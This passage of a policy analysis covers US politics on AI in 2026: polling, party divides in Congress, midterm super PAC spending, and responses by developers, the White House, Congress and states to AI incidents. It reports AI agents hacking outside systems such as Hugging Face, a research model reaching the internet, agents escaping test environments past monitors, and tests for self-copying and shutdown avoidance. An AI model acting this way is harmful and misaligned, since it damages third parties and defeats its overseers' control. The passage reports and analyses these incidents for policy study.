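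People can fear AI and still rank it low as an issue for ordinary reasons. They may answer "likely" without having thought about it much, or see no way for their vote to affect the outcome. Rent and grocery bills are also more immediate concerns. The low ranking matters more than the high level of fear for whether society corrects course. A legislator runs little risk by ignoring a danger that voters fear but rarely vote on, but can lose a seat by supporting an unpopular data centre. A powerful backlash against AI can bring cheaper electricity and better severance pay while leaving the rules on dangerous models unchanged.

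### Whom voters trust

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In an April 2026 poll, 51 percent of voters thought the Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent thought the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that by September the Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, about four in ten did. Only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better equipped to handle AI. An NBC News poll also found that voters trusted neither party, and that 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

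Distrust of both parties could help after a disaster, since people who favour neither party on an issue may be more willing to listen to investigators. Trust in the government itself is more partisan. In spring 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats very probably trusted the EU more than their own government because Trump was president. If so, the pattern may reverse when the other party wins the presidency, and the same federal inquiry into an AI disaster might convince mostly Republicans in 2027 but mostly Democrats under a later Democratic president.

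People in other countries are somewhat less worried about AI than Americans are. In an international Pew survey cited by Tech Brew (2025), 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 42 percent felt both equally, compared with 50 and 38 percent of Americans in 2025. These figures cover whole populations, so they don't show whether AI is less of a party issue abroad. A government elsewhere could find it easier to act if its parties agreed, but it would have less public concern to respond to.

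### Congress

The divide is much clearer among politicians. In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news organisation NOTUS, collected public statements and bills on AI from as many members of Congress as she could. She classified members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance it, and mixed if they fell in between. She found enough material to classify 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, a little under half of Congress. She then wrote to every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

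Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive, and less than 15 percent were generally critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent were generally critical, and less than 15 percent were generally positive. The gap in the share of critics is therefore around 45 points, about nine times the gap between the parties' voters on whether AI will harm the country.

Mathur calls her method subjective, and it probably exaggerates the contrast. It counted wanting safeguards as critical of AI and wanting fewer rules as positive, so the categories partly measure the old disagreement about regulation. A member could think AI extremely dangerous and still want faster permits for power lines. The method also left out members who had said nothing, who may have weaker views.

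She reclassified a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed after contacting them, many because their press staff objected to the label. Without those changes, the Democratic figure would have been nearly 70 percent too. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. Democrats were apparently uneasy about being seen as opponents of AI, while Republicans were comfortable being seen as supporters.

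The split is recent. In 2024 House leaders appointed twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation has since stopped, and he thinks Trump's early decision to leave the industry alone set Congress back. Not every Republican agrees with Trump's approach, though.

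In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, as had attorneys general and legislators from both parties. Senators agreed less about AI risk than the vote suggests. Some wanted to protect children, others wanted to protect states' powers, and some probably saw that the provision had already lost and did not want to be on record defending it. A senator could also support letting states regulate AI while opposing any federal rules.

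Among Republicans, a populist wing that distrusts large technology companies clashes fairly consistently with the party's allies in Silicon Valley. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is the wing's best-known critic of AI. Senate Republicans have also investigated AI companies over child safety. Democrats are divided too. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, sponsored a moratorium on data centres but says AI isn't inherently bad. Others worry about innovation or about losing donations from the industry, which spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

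### The case against new rules

Members of Congress who oppose new rules have serious reasons, most of which do not depend on believing that AI is safe. They most often cite competition with China. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, calls AI a question of national security as well as economics, and some Democrats share the concern about China. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, a rival government may end up with the most powerful systems, and the danger from AI may be just as great. Tan's model of a race supports part of this argument, because a penalty on only one of two rivals may make that one lose.

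Another reason is AI's potential benefits. Vince Fong, a California Republican, argues that regulating now would stifle innovation and deprive the country of them. Other members distrust regulators in general. Tom McClintock, also a California Republican, thinks AI could greatly improve human life and wants as little government involvement as possible. Someone who cares about safety could agree with him after seeing regulators write rules for a technology that has already changed.

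These reasons are stronger objections to some rules than to others. The argument about China is a strong objection to a national halt on AI development, but a much weaker one to making companies report serious incidents, which would hardly slow them down. None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation. They may mainly disagree with Democrats about how much to regulate, and a disaster could change views on that more easily than it could change a principle.

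Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with other countries such as China was highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. Voters may be wrong about a rival's intentions, so the poll doesn't refute the argument about China. But a politician who cited China to block safety rules after a disaster would have to persuade many voters who start with other priorities.

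### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas, and both made data centres central to their campaigns. Jon Ossoff comfortably won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, and in his victory speech he described technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

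In the exit polls, two thirds of voters told NBC News that AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. In the states CBS examined, most urban, suburban and rural voters were opposed.

Most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, but the issue may not have changed their votes, since Democrats were more opposed to begin with. Most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for Republican candidates.

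The elections also give little idea of what the winners' supporters want done. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that these voters were united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. The national swing was so strong that a Democrat who ignored AI might have won many of the same seats. To measure the effect of campaigning on data centres, researchers would have to compare similar districts where Democrats did and did not do so. The votes in 43 cities to restrict data centres are better evidence because people there decided the question directly, but they don't show how voters would regulate the AI models that run in those centres.

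The result could still make AI more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. It also reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Hearings might reveal useful facts. But if Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic campaign against Trump's allies, they may discount those facts, even the ones about dangers they already fear.

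### Two groups that claimed success

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The figures are from an NDTV Profit (2026) report published while a few races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
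| Best-known backers | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Both networks support the development of AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. They were far from the largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

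The success rates are very weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have a 50 percent chance, should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had 41. Public First backed fewer candidates, so a few close races could change its rate a lot.

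Industry money often failed in competitive races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the defeat of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on which committees are counted. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. That count reflects crypto more than AI, since more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race alone.

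The two networks competed mostly in the primaries, where each party's voters choose its candidates. In the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future could reasonably present this as a warning to other legislators. But the race also mobilised its opponents. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Both networks mostly stayed out of contested races in the general election.

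Public First's other winners include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote far-reaching AI laws in Colorado and California and will both enter the House. But several Republicans backed by an affiliated committee lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and the network did better with Democrats. If that continues, AI safety may have few knowledgeable supporters among Republicans. The network can still find Republican allies, such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom it supported and who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

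Candidates who received industry money did not always side with their funders. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds received more than $2 million in advertising from the network in his successful run for governor of Florida, then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than industry money.

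Both networks could claim success partly because they need different things from Congress. Supporters of stricter rules need a House majority, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign, while opponents only have to stop a bill at one of those points and may need just a few friendly senators. A spokesman for Leading the Future made the same point about the 60 votes after the election.

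But Leading the Future also wants a single national system that would override state rules, and the bill to create it would need 60 votes in the Senate as well. As long as neither side has those votes, the industry is protected from strict federal rules, but California, Colorado and New York can go on regulating AI companies.

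## How institutions responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during their developers' tests. The best-known target was Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

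Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing from early November, notes that no incident disclosed by then had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The summer therefore tested how institutions respond to a near miss, which is only part of what the two views disagree about. A strong response to a near miss would be better evidence of how institutions would handle a catastrophe than a weak one. Legislators who act on a break-in would probably also act on a disaster, unless the disaster divided them first. But people often find near misses reassuring, so legislators who responded weakly to one might still act after several hundred deaths.

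Some measures that look like responses to the incidents may have had other causes. OpenAI had signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and the midterm elections were approaching. Dates help separate the causes, because the incidents can't have prompted a measure drafted before July. The incidents may still have helped get such a measure adopted.

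| American measure | Is it binding? | Did it begin before the incidents? | Did it cross party lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training, August and September | No | No | Not a party matter |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | No, though Trump ordered voluntary checks on new models in June | Nobody voted; the president and six companies signed it |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Only if it passes | Yes, as a draft of 4 June | Yes at first, in doubt since November |
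| Senate bill under negotiation | Only if it passes | Unclear | Yes, but the talks stalled |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Democrats run the state |
| California SB 813 | Yes, but it mainly concerns auditors | Yes | Democrats run the state |

### The developers

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and moved resources into safety.

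The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This time OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

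No law required either pause, and both came within weeks of a failure. They are the easiest responses to trace to the incidents, and they support Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that developers will see problems and fix them. But the company that had failed also decided when it was safe to start again. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

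The incidents also changed what some executives said in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, although the three had usually disagreed about regulation. Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

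A joint slowdown would be more useful than these separate decisions. In Tan's model of a race, fear of catastrophe restrains a developer only if it thinks its rival might also hold back, and a public promise from three rivals could give each of them reason to think so. But American antitrust law discourages such a promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but until it does, a company's lawyers have a reason to advise against joining one.

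Anthropic has also asked for binding rules. The draft bill it shared with members of Congress would require the largest developers to test their models, report major incidents and submit to regular outside review. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster soon, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. All agencies except the Department of Commerce would lose the power to suspend a model. The ideas come from a framework Anthropic published in June, before the Hugging Face attack. A sceptic could add that the bill would protect developers from stricter regulators and override some state laws.

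### The White House

In June, before the incidents, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before release, apparently in response to the hacking abilities of new models. He did not make the scheme compulsory after the incidents. On 14 September, he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to do four things:

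1. Monitor its models for dangerous abilities, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outsider assess it too.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing both.

The promise about hacking is a fairly clear sign that the incidents influenced the text. The rest resembles existing state laws and bills.

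Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or settle on a testing method. A company can therefore choose its own examiner, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008.

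The accord also resembles the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. Presidents of both parties have thus relied on voluntary commitments, and the later one did so after AI agents had broken into real systems.

Officials have since made the promises a little firmer by attaching dates to them, so a missed deadline would at least be visible. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by 31 January.

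Trump's new task force on AI may go further. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and has 120 days from 4 October, or until about 1 February, to report. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody's website. Trump opposes new binding rules, but if the task force recommends mandatory reporting and he accepts it, a very minor incident will have helped to produce one.

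### Congress

The leading House bill began as a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its safety rules, which would apply to companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

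The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That was a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the draft had come out seven weeks before the bill. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

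In the Senate, two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes their plan as a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. By 14 September they were discussing whether government auditors should test the products themselves, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The pressure on the negotiators came partly from the agents' attacks on outside systems and from warnings by researchers who had left AI companies.

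The talks failed to produce a bill before the election. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

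This episode fits neither view easily. Leading members of both parties took the danger seriously enough to negotiate, which a fully politicised Congress would not have done. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed for a vote on their own bill. But the House was due to sit for only one week between mid-September and the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. A Republican senator who privately favoured the bill had little reason to defy Trump, who would probably veto it.

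Congress moved faster on AI's electricity costs than on the dangers of the models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance a bill introduced only in September that would change federal permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. A scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China then took up much of the autumn, and House leaders of both parties backed new export restrictions. These might keep powerful chips from a rival, but they would not make an American company's tests safer.

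### The new majorities

The Democrats' victory in November made stricter bills more likely to get a hearing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not accepted the changes, and she might go ahead without him. The rewrite came days after the election but months after the incidents, so the change in power seems the more likely reason for it.

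Other Democrats have proposed much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

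Some of the new proposals are bipartisan. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack others, which is close to what happened in July. A new House caucus on AI safety has two Democratic chairs and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. According to Lau and colleagues, one of its jobs is to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, by finding the causes and informing Congress. If members of both parties trust its findings, the caucus could help with recognition after a larger accident.

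Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. That looks reachable on a narrow bill, since Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hopes to find common ground on catastrophic risk. To override a veto they would need two thirds of each chamber, so 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives, a large part of the president's party, would have to vote against him.

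Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a special committee on AI, while some incoming chairs in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their own committees' powers. Such disputes have long slowed legislation in Congress, and they would continue even if both parties fully agreed about AI.

### The states and preemption

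State legislatures passed binding rules while Congress was still negotiating. Illinois SB 315 requires safety audits of the most advanced models, and California SB 813 sets up a process for validating the people who audit AI. Crowell & Moring credit the break-ins with helping to prompt a wave of state laws. The break-ins can be only part of the explanation, because the House draft of early June already seemed to borrow from Illinois's work, and SB 813 dates from 2025. But California's governor signed new AI laws after the incidents, when a veto would have been harder to defend.

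Democrats control both states, so neither law shows whether the parties can agree. Utah is a better test. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Republican primary voters did not punish him for wanting AI rules, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

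Whether these laws last depends partly on federal preemption. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Colorado nonetheless replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on a court challenge to the 2024 law by xAI and the Justice Department. Only Congress could clearly settle the question, and its proposals have changed a good deal.

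| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House discussion draft | States could not regulate how companies build models for three years |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | States could not add duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| September | Senate talks | States could not enforce their own laws on certain catastrophic risks |
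| 19 November | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | State laws more protective than the federal one would stand |

Trahan's revision would make the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could set stricter rules but not looser ones. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident, for example, Utah could later shorten the deadline to 15 days, which a ceiling would prevent. The federal deadline would still override a state law that allowed 60 days.

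The industry argues for a ceiling because a company trains one model for the whole country and can't easily obey fifty sets of rules. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting rules is more convincing than the estimate, especially where states ask for the same information in different forms.

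Federal preemption of state AI rules could help safety if the federal rules were strict and well enforced, because they would cover developers in every state. If the federal rules were weak, preemption would undo the only binding corrections the country has. The June draft carried a further risk because its audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Whether corrections last may depend as much on the details of preemption as on whether a safety bill passes.

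### Other governments

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI needed safety measures, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), and on the 25th the American side announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits either country to limit anything. The talks could still matter, because a government that sees its rival take accidents seriously may become less sure that the rival will race ahead regardless. Republicans could also hardly describe the dialogue as a concession by Democrats.

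The European Union had less need to start from scratch because it had adopted a binding AI law in 2024. Its most visible change that summer was to delay part of that law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. European officials had proposed the delay in 2025, and those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring or medical devices, not the testing of advanced models, so the delay is weak evidence of indifference to the incidents. It does show that a change already near the end of the legislative process can go through even when recent events give reason for stricter rules.

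### Were the incidents exaggerated?

Some researchers think the public learned the wrong lesson. In their view, the incidents showed that companies had built weak test environments, and an agent that escapes a weak environment has not defeated a serious attempt to control it. The Indian Express describes a new essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor partly revise their earlier position. They concede that companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting the gaps. But the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, people could still intervene, and the agents showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own.

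Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University in Canada, thinks the language helps AI companies avoid blame, because they call a system autonomous and hard to control when it does something spectacular, but call it a tool that somebody misused when the harm is ordinary. If people come to believe that only the developers understand these systems, the developers will also have the most say over what counts as a risk.

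These criticisms count strongly against the claim that humans are already losing control, but less against taking the incidents seriously. The failures happened at wealthy companies with strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, and if such companies neglect basic controls, ordinary businesses will probably neglect them too. Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument, however, relied on organisations being careful. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* says outsiders now clearly feel the effects of what these companies do internally.

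The September escape is also awkward for the sceptics, because it came a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards. In the company's own exercise during the pause, agents again found ways out of their restricted environments. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily have used without its monitors detecting them. This suggests that one layer of defence was working, although OpenAI was judging its own defences.

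The remedy depends on which reading is right. If poor security was the problem, companies need better test environments and courts should make them pay when those fail, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Slowing the development of new models becomes much easier to justify if agents begin to defeat serious attempts to contain them. This test is useful because people can agree on it in advance, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a serious attempt. Otherwise, a sceptic can dismiss any defence as weak after it fails.

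### The four conditions so far

The incidents threatened nobody's ability to respond, so they provide no evidence about survival.

Within three months, developers, senators of both parties and the head of Trump's task force had all treated the break-ins as a sign of a wider problem, but they disagreed about what the problem was. Clayton saw it as a matter of companies answering for their products, Sanders saw a national emergency, and Trump saw no need for new powers. Voters' fear for the future of humankind did not measurably rise. The sharpest division over new rules was between the president and members of both parties in Congress, and Republicans also disagreed among themselves. This split is less partisan than the response to Covid-19 was, but it has blocked a federal law as effectively as a more partisan one would have.

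The record on remedies is weaker. OpenAI's repairs are the clearest example of a response to the incidents that probably reduced the danger, but outsiders have not confirmed all of them. The accord covers more companies but cannot compel any of them. The binding state laws began before the incidents. Congress had passed no safety law for advanced models by early December.

Five months is a short time to pass a federal law, however. Congress took 22 months after Lehman's failure to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, and a law that took as long after the break-in would pass in May 2028. The drug law of 1962 passed in about three months, but injuries to infants had created more pressure to act than a break-in at a software company does. Suppose the correction view implies a 15 percent chance of a federal law within five months of a near miss, and the politicisation view implies 5 percent. Since no law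 has passed, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should lower the probability of the correction view only from 50 percent to about 47.

Durability is the hardest condition to judge. One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, but a short pause can be long enough if the repairs hold. The accord's first deadline is 31 December, the new Congress meets in January, and the task force's report is due around 1 February. If both chambers pass a version of the FRONTIER Act and Trump vetoes it, the remedy will have failed even though most legislators recognised the danger. If Republicans who negotiated in September vote against a similar bill because Democrats now lead it, that will be much stronger evidence for the politicisation view than anything that happened in 2026.

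## Forecasts and expected outcomes

No AI incident of 2026 is known to have caused mass deaths, so none can show how people would respond to a disaster that kills thousands. Some forecasters have estimated how much danger AI would pose after such a disaster. A simple calculation can then show how much depends on whether society corrects course, and when party politics would improve or worsen the outcome.

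### What forecasters expect after a disaster

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, and most of them did research on AI safety or related subjects. The other eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and two were specialists.

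Two groups of forecasters, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical of it, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent in the concerned group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

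The participants also said how their estimates would change if "escalating warning shots" happened by 2030. This meant two events:

1. AI kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion in damage within three days.
2. Within three years of the first event, AI kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion in damage, again within three days.

An event counted if AI acted on its own or if nobody could have caused the harm without major advances in AI. A terrorist's AI-designed biological weapon would count, but drone attacks in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could have happened without those advances. Damage alone was enough, so two very expensive software failures could meet the definition even if nobody died.

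Participants considered this question twice, first for about ten minutes and later for about an hour. They also spent ten minutes on a single warning shot, defined as an event that kills more than 10,000 people or does more than $10 billion in damage. The table gives the median answers. The researchers calculated the last column from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Existential risk if it happens | Existential risk if it doesn't |
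|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning shot (ten minutes) | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (an hour) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

One online post about warning shots claims that two escalating disasters would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent, but after an hour's thought their estimate rose to 1.30 percent. The post may have mistakenly used their estimate after a single warning shot or the probability they gave to the escalating disasters, both of which were 0.25 percent.

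The institute has also said that the concerned group would lower its estimate, which is true of the longer exercise, where the group's median was 17 percent if the disasters happened and 23 percent if they didn't. But in the ten-minute version, the same group went up to 37 percent. Individual answers also varied widely. Even after an hour, one concerned participant put the risk at 90 percent if the disasters happened and another put it at 6 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues question how robust such forecasts are, and with eleven people in a group, one or two changes of mind could move the median a lot.

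### Why the groups move in opposite directions

The sceptics expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of danger. Two disasters, the second worse than the first, would suggest that they were wrong about both. The second disaster would count especially against the correction view, because the response to the first would have failed to prevent it. But three years is a short time to correct course. Congress took almost two years to pass a banking law after the 2008 financial crisis.

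The concerned group already expected dangerous AI, so its members would learn less from a disaster, and it might frighten governments into acting while they still could. Some members reasoned similarly about whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A few said such a finding would leave them less worried, either because it would prompt new policies or because it would show that the tests worked.

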